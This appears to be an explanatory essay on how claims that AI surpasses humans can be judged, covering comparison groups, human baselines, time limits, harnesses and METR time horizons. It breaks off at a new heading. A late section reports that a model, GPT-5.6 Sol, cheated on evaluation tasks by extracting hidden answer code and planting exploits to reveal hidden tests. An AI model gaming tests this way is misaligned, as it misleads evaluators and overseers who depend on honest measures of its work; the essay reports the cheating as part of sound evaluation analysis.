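# Does AI already surpass humans, and how can claims of superhuman ability be judged?

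## What a claim of superhuman AI asserts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do with their minds, such as playing a board game, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Machines already surpass the best humans at some of this work. Chess is the undisputed example. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today's chess programs are rated far above any person in history. Most other comparisons are less clear. A program might read scans better than three out of four radiologists, or it might solve puzzles that ordinary people can solve for several hundred times less money. People still disagree about how many tasks machines do better than humans as clearly as they do chess, what standard to judge them by, and how much their performance costs.

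Some of that dispute is only about the word. *Superhuman?*, an essay from when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading language model, counts a system as superhuman if it does better than most humans, or most experts. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to grade AI systems, reserves the word for a system that outperforms 100% of humans. A program that diagnoses better than nine doctors in ten is therefore superhuman by the essay's definition but not by the paper's, even if no one disputes the facts about the program. A claim of superhuman ability becomes testable once the speaker says which humans the system beats, at which task, under which conditions and by which measure.

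### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program, usually one trained on data, that takes an input and generates an output. A language model, for example, takes in text and generates more text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with the parts needed to make a usable product, such as an interface and content filters. An AI agent is a system that can plan towards a goal, work through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, use websites or hand part of the job to another agent.

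The harness is the software that testers put around a model during a test, and it sets the model's tools, its memory and the number of steps it may take. It makes it harder to say whether the model or the whole system has outperformed humans. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue for testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable anyway. They concede that the intelligence a tester credits to a model then depends, awkwardly, on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

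A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The human baseline is the score a group of people earned on the same tasks. For a test of general mental abilities, Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the machine.

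Many published baselines are more modest, and researchers have computed them in different ways. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, lists several: the average score of a few judges (often online workers) on a random part of the test, a majority vote among the judges, the rate at which annotators agree with each other, and the score of experts, typically the researchers who created the dataset.

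Whether a program counts as superhuman can depend on how the human answers are combined. Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A program that scores 90% does better than their average but worse than their majority vote.

A headline about superhuman AI may rest on a small difference in benchmark scores. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, averages scores across a series of English-language tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, had reached 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for the human baseline, and warned that this did not mean the model was ahead on every task. The result supports the claim that one model's average on one set of tasks exceeded the average of one group of people, but not the claim that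 AI now understands English better than people do.

### The form of a complete claim

Written out in full, a claim that AI surpasses humans has six components:

> System S beats comparison group H at task T, under conditions C, by measure M, at cost K.

To claim that an AI is superhuman is to claim that a system beats a comparison group at a task, under certain conditions, by some measure and at some cost. The system is a particular version of a model in a particular harness. The comparison group may be ordinary adults, working experts, the world's best individual or a team. The task has to be narrow enough to test, such as "finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray" rather than "medicine". The conditions are the time allowed, the tools, the information each side has and the number of attempts. The measure turns performance into a result, such as a score, a win rate or a judge's preference. The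 cost is everything spent to get the result. A claim that the system and the comparison group cannot be told apart by that measure is a claim of parity.

Safety researchers already ask for most of this. Because a result can depend heavily on how the tester configured the system, Casper and colleagues want evaluation reports to document the system version, the environment, the task, how testers drew out the system's best performance, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that link the test to real-world risk. A claim that AI surpasses humans also needs a comparison group and a cost, which their list omits. Omitting them is reasonable in a safety test, since a system that can plan a cyberattack is dangerous even if a human hacker would charge less.

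Superhuman ability is harder to measure when people supply the correct answers. In a two-player game, a program can show it by beating the best players. But in a labelling task, such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, researchers usually treat human answers as the truth, so a program is marked wrong when it correctly labels an example that the annotators got wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) addresses this by using only the imperfect human labels to estimate how accurate both the people and the program are against true answers that nobody can observe. Under the paper's assumptions, the method gave a high probability that a number of recent models were superhuman on several large language tasks.

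Two years later, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reached a different verdict on benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU). It found faults in the test data, measures and methods that favoured the machines or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that nobody could claim the opposite either without properly designed experiments. I don't think the two papers flatly contradict each other, because a model can label a dataset more accurately than its annotators did even if the dataset is a poor test of language understanding. The 2021 paper is mostly about M, while the 2023 paper is also about T and C. The second paper's caution matters for everything that follows, because showing that a claim of AI superiority is unsupported does not show that humans are ahead.

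### A pocket calculator against an accountant

The six components are easier to see in a simple contest, such as working out 500 multiplications, each of two four-digit numbers. An accountant with pencil and paper needs about two minutes for each, so the whole list takes nearly seventeen hours and, at $60 an hour, costs $1,000. A clerk with a pocket calculator needs ten seconds for each and finishes in 83 minutes. These figures are invented but plausible. The calculator wins easily. We can now change one component at a time and keep the others fixed.

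| Component | In the original claim | One change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A calculator, with a clerk pressing the keys | The calculator alone | It never starts; the accountant wins |
| Comparison group | One accountant | 500 accountants, with one sum each | They finish in about two minutes, against 83 |
| Task | 500 multiplications | A company's annual accounts | The calculator cannot decide which year a bill belongs to; the accountant wins |
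| Conditions | The accountant has pencil and paper | The list arrives as a file and the accountant has a spreadsheet | One formula fills the column; the accountant wins |
| Measure | Time to finish | Marks for written working that an auditor can follow | The calculator leaves none; the accountant wins |
| Cost | Less than the accountant's $1,000 | The calculator costs $5,000 and serves for this list only | It is still faster, but no longer cheaper, so the claim fails |

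People who compare AI with humans make all of these changes, often without saying so. A tester lets a model search the web but gives the human volunteers no tools. A company reports the best of many attempts and leaves out what the attempts cost. A newspaper turns a score on exam questions into a claim about a profession, which is like going from a claim about multiplication to one about accounting.

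People are more tempted to take that last step with AI than with calculators. Nobody infers from a calculator's speed that it could run an accounts department. But when a system writes fluently about tax law, people may infer that it has the related skills, because in a person that fluency would be good evidence of them. *Superhuman?* compares AI to an alien intelligence with its own strengths and limits, to make the point that beating people at one task does not mean a system can do related tasks at a human level.

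Morris and colleagues place calculator software at "No AI", the lowest level of their scheme, even though it does arithmetic better than people. Many machines have long outperformed people at well-defined tasks, and drawing any conclusion about intelligence from that requires further argument.

### One task, most tasks, nearly all tasks

People often confuse three claims about AI. The first is that a system is superhuman at a particular task. The second is that a system performs at a human level across most tasks, which is roughly what researchers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third, and most ambitious, is that a system far surpasses humans across nearly all tasks, which researchers call artificial superintelligence (ASI).

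Morris and colleagues keep them apart by grading performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does at a task relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so that only people fluent in English count in a comparison of English writing. Above an entry level called Emerging, their grades are:

- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
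- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than every human

Generality is the range of tasks over which the system reaches a given grade. Their table has only two values for it, narrow and general. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman and narrow. In 2023, ChatGPT was general but only Emerging, because it wrote short essays competently but was still poor at mathematics and at getting facts right. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider two values too few and propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. They have a point, because a system can master many more tasks than chess without mastering all of them.

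People who accept the general idea of AGI still define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues match the median standard to their Competent grade and OpenAI's to Exceptional, two grades higher. A system could therefore meet one organisation's definition of AGI and fall well short of another's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have accepted this. He told an interviewer in 2024 that the two of them would probably not agree on even the year AGI arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

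Definitions of superintelligence have the same difficulty with the comparison group. For Morris and colleagues, a superintelligence does a wide range of tasks better than any individual human, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and the machine must beat them reliably in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because otherwise they could, in principle, build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

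These claims do not become true of a system in a fixed order. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) describes a hypothetical company that unveils a human-level AI which can neither multiply 317 by 913 nor memorise a phone number, and defends it on the ground that most people can't do these things either. No real system is like that. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

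Each claim also needs different evidence to settle it. A match, or a few hundred test items, can settle a claim about one task. Morris and colleagues point out that a claim of AGI can be refuted by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Confirming the claim is much harder, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide what share the system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect that share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and decline to name a figure. For superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, no tester can assemble the human competitors, so any verdict would have to be extrapolated from smaller comparisons.

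## Which humans the AI is compared with

A company that claims its AI beats humans at tax questions could have tested it against passers-by, accountants or the best tax lawyer in the country. The AI might beat the passers-by but lose to the lawyer. The table below lists possible comparison groups from weakest to strongest, using an invented exam of 100 tax questions on which the AI gets 75 right.

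| Comparison group | Invented score | AI, at 75 | What a win would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | 25 | Wins | Most people would do better to ask the AI than to answer themselves |
| Median accountant | 55 | Wins | It does better than half the profession |
| Average tax specialist | 70 | Wins narrowly | It does better than the person an accountant would typically consult |
| Best single specialist | 85 | Loses | No individual beats it, which is how Morris and colleagues define "superhuman" |
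| Four specialists who confer | 90 | Loses | Putting a small team on the question would not help |
| All specialists pooled, so that a question counts if anyone got it right | 97 | Loses | It answers questions that nobody in the group can |

Each row compares the same AI with a different group of people. Which row matters depends on who would otherwise do the work. Someone who can't afford an accountant needs to know whether the AI does better than their own guess, while a law firm needs to know whether it does better than the firm's specialists.

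On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, AI is compared with the average expert. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, report that specialists in the relevant field average about 70%, while leading models score 85–88%. This is good evidence that the models beat the average specialist on these questions, but it doesn't show whether they beat the best specialists, some of whom may well score above 90%.

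### Beginners and record holders at Atari

Video games show how far apart two human baselines for the same task can be. Researchers have long tested game-playing programs on about sixty games for the Atari console. Since a point in one game is worth more than a point in another, they convert each result into a human-normalised score:

> normalised score = (AI − random) / (human − random)

"Random" is the score of a player who presses buttons at random, and "human" is the score of the human baseline. Random play therefore gets 0% and the baseline gets 100%. In the video game Breakout, the usual values are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. A program that scores 59.3 is 57.6 points above random play, twice the human's margin of 28.8, so it gets 200%.

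These human scores come from a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, and researchers disagree about what sort of player they represent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes them as professional scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), call them a beginner's. They looked up the world records for 58 of the games and found that the median record was about 4,400% on the usual scale, which means that in a typical game the record holder beat random play by about 44 times as much as the 2015 human score did.

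Toromanoff and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that 100% meant matching the world record. The median score of Rainbow, the leading program at the time, fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. Their improved program, Rainbow-IQN, beat four records under stricter rules and with no time limit, but its median was 3.1%.

The record baseline puts the programs at a disadvantage, though. A record is one person's best game, perhaps after years of practice at a single title, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues scored each program on its average over 100 consecutive games. Comparing the average or best scores of both would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap, but I'd be surprised if this mismatch accounted for most of a factor of 44.

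Another problem with averaging over games is that a few games with high ceilings can raise the mean enormously while the program still trails the record holders in most of the others. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean normalised score of 10,077% over 57 games, but its program beat the world record in only 24 of them. Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so even a perfect player gets only 118%, while a program that scores 400 at Breakout gets 1,383%.

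### When people pool their answers

If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving any problem, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so between them they solve about 97% of the problems. An AI that solves 60% solves twice as many as each person does alone, but far fewer than the group.

The pooled score depends on how many of the ten people must solve a problem for it to count. The group scores 85% if at least two must solve it, and 5% if more than half must. The same set of answers can give a human baseline of 5%, 30%, 85% or 97%.

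Pooling gives the group ten attempts at each problem, while the AI gets one. With four independent attempts, the AI would also reach 97%. Pooling also assumes that someone can pick the right answer out of ten, which may be impossible without an answer key. Real people's failures also overlap. If all ten had learned the same methods and got stuck on the same problems, their pooled score would stay close to 30%.

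In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that shows the effect with mathematicians. About forty people took part, either exceptional undergraduates or specialists who had a PhD or were working towards one. In eight teams of four or five, they had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, a 300-question benchmark that ranges from upper-undergraduate problems to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, a leading mathematics prize. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or consult outsiders. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

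The teams competed against OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, then the leading system on the benchmark. It solved 22% of the questions (five), while the average team solved 19% and the eight teams combined solved 35% (eight). Individual teams solved between three and six questions, so the AI beat the average team by less than one question. Every question it solved was also solved by at least one team. Epoch AI treats the AI and the average team as roughly equal, which seems right for a test this small.

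The average team score probably understates what a properly staffed human team could do, because Epoch AI wanted every team to include specialists in all four advanced fields and none did. The pooled score overstates it, because pooling gives humans eight attempts. The write-up's estimate for these questions is roughly 20–30%.

Estimating a human baseline for the whole benchmark is harder still. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. Reweighting the results to match FrontierMath's mix raises the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. But the same adjustment predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. The write-up includes this mismatch and expresses doubt about the adjustment. Since the prediction for o4-mini is nearly double its actual score, the human estimates may well be too high too.

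Epoch AI also picked questions that needed less background knowledge or suited the participants, in order to compare reasoning. Nobody knows all the fields that FrontierMath covers, and Epoch AI considers it very likely that AI was already ahead of people on the full set if breadth of knowledge counts. Newer models now score far above every figure from the contest.

### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI-2

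ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two commonly cited human results: the average person scores 60%, and each puzzle has been solved by at least two people.

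An average score of 60% is compatible with a "human score" of 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, about nine or ten people tried each puzzle. If each of nine people had an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would succeed on 99.6% of puzzles. An AI that scored 80% would comfortably beat the average person but still fall short of the "human score".

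But the 100% human score also reflects how the puzzles were chosen. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 people from many occupations, who each received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. A weaker group would therefore have left fewer puzzles in the benchmark, but the human score would still be 100%.

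The human average also depends on which attempts are counted and how they are grouped. Chollet and colleagues report that 62% of all attempts succeeded, including attempts at puzzles that never entered the benchmark. They also give 66% for attempts taken together and 75% for results grouped by puzzle. An AI that scored 70% would be above the first two averages and below the third.

Comparisons with the older ARC-AGI-1 can mislead for the same reason. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the 98% human score on ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The designers made the second version harder, but its human score of 100% makes the puzzles look easier for people than the first version's.

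A pooled score is useful for checking whether puzzles are broken or impossible. *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at least one of about ten randomly assigned online workers could find the solution, and took this as evidence that the puzzles are within reach of human intelligence. But a pooled score is little help in judging whether an AI outperforms a typical person.

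*ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, keeps the puzzles that people fail. Its participants averaged 69%, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two of them. One of the remaining tasks depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. Because the designers kept such tasks, the 96% is a finding about people, whereas ARC-AGI-2's 100% follows from its rule of including only tasks that at least two people solved. The newer ARC-AGI-3 keeps that rule.

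### How researchers find and test the humans

Once researchers have chosen a comparison group, they still have to recruit people, motivate them and give them the same test as the machine. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. It concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the difference between people and models reliably. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list the common faults: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

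SuperGLUE, where DeBERTa narrowly beat the human baseline, has several of these faults. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* found that on most of SuperGLUE's tasks the humans had answered only 100 questions, while the models answered the full test. On BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions, those 100 were 3% of the total. The humans scored 89.0% and the best model 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the model's lead could be due to which questions the humans happened to get.

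Pay varied widely too. The workers who set the human score on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, while those on some other tasks earned $23.75. On another reading task, where the pay was undisclosed, people got 18% of yes-or-no judgements wrong. Low pay may explain some of these poor scores, but nobody has shown this by retesting the same people at higher pay. Benchmark creators also often did not report who the workers were or what instructions they had received.

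Other choices favour the humans. For six of its ten tasks, SuperGLUE used only workers who scored at or above the median in a trial round, then took a majority vote of five. Both steps tend to raise the human score. The "humans" in headlines about these results are therefore committees of selected workers.

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations on designing, running and reporting a baseline into a checklist, which they used for their review and offer to other researchers. A separate standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), covers reports on whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to describe:

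- who the human participants were and how the testers recruited them
- how the testers got people to perform at their best
- what the people scored, and how their test differed from the AI's

A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer some other point of comparison. A developer who claims that a model is "above human average" would not meet even these modest requirements without specifying which humans the model was compared with.

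### Whether humans are the right yardstick

Some researchers think better baselines would not solve the problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a human test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument rests on how psychologists build tests. A trait such as extraversion is not directly visible, so a test infers it from answers:

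> Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the answer to question i, ξ is the person's true level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects that trait, αᵢ is the question's baseline, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate these values from human answers. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that members with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they are in. If λᵢ is different for language models, a model and a person with the same score may have different levels of the trait.

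Comparing a model with the human average can be misleading on personality tests. Human averages on a five-point scale tend to fall near the middle, and many tests reverse the scoring of some questions. A model that picks the same option every time can therefore score like an average person.

This objection is strong against the claim that a model has an IQ of 130, but much weaker against the claim that a model answers more tax questions correctly than accountants do, because the second claim doesn't assume a hidden trait. To support the second claim, a test must give the model and a stated group of accountants the same questions and mark their answers fairly. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing a model's scores with people's can reveal something about its capabilities.

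*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks which compare an AI working alone with a human working alone push developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should instead measure how much people achieve with AI. The paper cites research in which making a model more accurate on its own could make the human–AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

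But Kulveit and colleagues want to keep standalone tests, which they say answer a different question. A self-driving car, for instance, has to be safe on its own. Their proposal also suggests comparing the AI with experts who have its help. If these experts do no better than the AI alone, they add nothing to the result.

Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with the whole world's population instead of a local sample of people. They give each question a level, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who would answer it correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI's level would then mean the same thing on different tests, unlike a percentage score.

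Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate p from the results of smaller groups and what it has learned about populations. The best versions of this method had low errors on groups with known results, which is encouraging but is weaker evidence about people who haven't been tested. A question that few people can answer also isn't necessarily difficult. Very few people in the world could name the mayor of a particular village, but anyone who lives there would find it easy.

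## How time, tools and scoring change the winner

Who wins depends on the test conditions as well as the comparison group. The same AI can beat the same people when everyone has two hours and lose to them when everyone has thirty-two. Its score can also rise from middling to near-perfect because a tester changed how it keeps its notes.

### Short and long deadlines

The best-known evidence on the effect of time comes from RE-Bench, a benchmark released in 2024 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes it as seven machine-learning research-engineering problems, designed to compare agents and human experts under time limits. In one, contestants must restore a language model's performance after the testers have scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. Contestants can keep improving their score until time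 runs out.

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour scores are partly pooled for both agents and experts, because METR added up the time from separate attempts and kept the best score, and no expert worked for 32 hours at a stretch.

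The crossover probably happens because an agent can write and test several solutions while a person is still reading the code, but agents in 2024 used the later hours less well than people did. *FML-bench* (2026) credits RE-Bench with recording scores over time, while most similar tests report only the final score. It also notes that RE-Bench doesn't standardise the agents' software, so one agent may beat another because it has a better code editor.

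These results are now out of date. In a March 2026 post, METR (2026) gave pass rates for the five RE-Bench problems it still uses. On four of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, up from between 0% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth every time. The crossover has very probably moved, but these results don't show that it has disappeared, because passing a problem isn't the same as beating the experts' best work over 32 hours.

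No single benchmark has taken RE-Bench's place. Some newer ones have longer tasks. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Others are closer to real research. *ResearchGym* (2026) has five tasks with 39 sub-tasks, and in one run an agent beat the human reference solution to a problem from a leading machine-learning conference, though agents did this unreliably. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build the software for developing other agents. *1GC-7RC* (2026) has shorter tasks, with limits of 40 to 120 minutes each. METR has also restated the crossover in money, as an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder, a technology news site, describes as the budget below which the AI is better value and above which the human is.

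### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the third puzzle benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions. They have to find out by trying what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and the score compares the AI's number of actions with theirs:

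> level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took to complete the level and *h* is the number the median person took. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needed 50, it scores 4%, and the testers stop the run at that point. An unfinished level scores zero, a cap limits the credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more than early ones.

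Only moves count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score carries no penalty for time spent reasoning. This favors a machine that can compute for as long as its operator will pay. The human testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes each.

A score of 100% also doesn't represent an average person's performance, because *h* comes only from people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

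That post examined why OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark although it was good at other games. The researchers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. This was like making a chess player start each turn with a list of recent moves and a few short notes, but no memory of the plan behind them. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction, summarising the earlier record when it got too long instead of deleting old moves. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text.

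In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on a semi-private set of games and published results for two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

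| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its best adapter run was also cheaper than its best Standard run.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. This is a good reason to use it for ranking models. For comparing a model with people, the adapter seems fairer, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. By this benchmark's measure, it is therefore past parity with the people who could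 do the task, a stronger result than beating the average tester. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Some harnesses that raise scores are less defensible. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers built with particular public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the researchers. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

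Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the improvement is about eightfold, not nearly thirteenfold.

### How researchers compute a time horizon

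RE-Bench gives a separate score for each time budget. A time horizon combines results on tasks of many lengths into a single figure, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human needs, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

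METR works it out in four steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, its length is two hours. If METR has no reliable times, experts estimate the length.
2. The AI agent attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
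3. METR fits a curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the results.
4. METR reads the horizon off the curve.

When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving it for 80% gives:

> 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The gap between the two horizons depends on β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 6 hours when β is 2, 3 hours when β is 1, and 1 hour 11 minutes when β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the last case in METR's March analysis, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A report could therefore credit the same model, on the same tasks, with doing either a day and a half of human work or an hour of it.

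The curve is so shallow partly because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. In the March post, METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell even though the altered results were strictly better, because failures on short tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve.

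The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the public ones, which include RE-Bench, cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

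Neither the 50% nor the 80% time horizon marks human level, because METR times only the people who succeed and leaves out how often people fail. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes setting the horizon at the longest task on which the AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is closer to what people mean by surpassing humans, but it depends on how hard the testers tried. If they gave up on long tasks because the pay wasn't worth it, the AI would look superhuman too early.

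### When the model breaks the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

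| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Scoring an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may be false. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which have the most influence on the far end of the curve. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

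METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, so the 270-hour figure is extrapolated far beyond the evidence. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

The standard method is the easiest to defend when comparing AI with people, because a client who hired a programmer would not accept a copy of the answer key as finished work. But a human contractor usually knows what the client would object to, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions don't rule out a shortcut, the score partly measures how well each person or model guesses the tester's intentions.

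### Faulty questions and leaked answers

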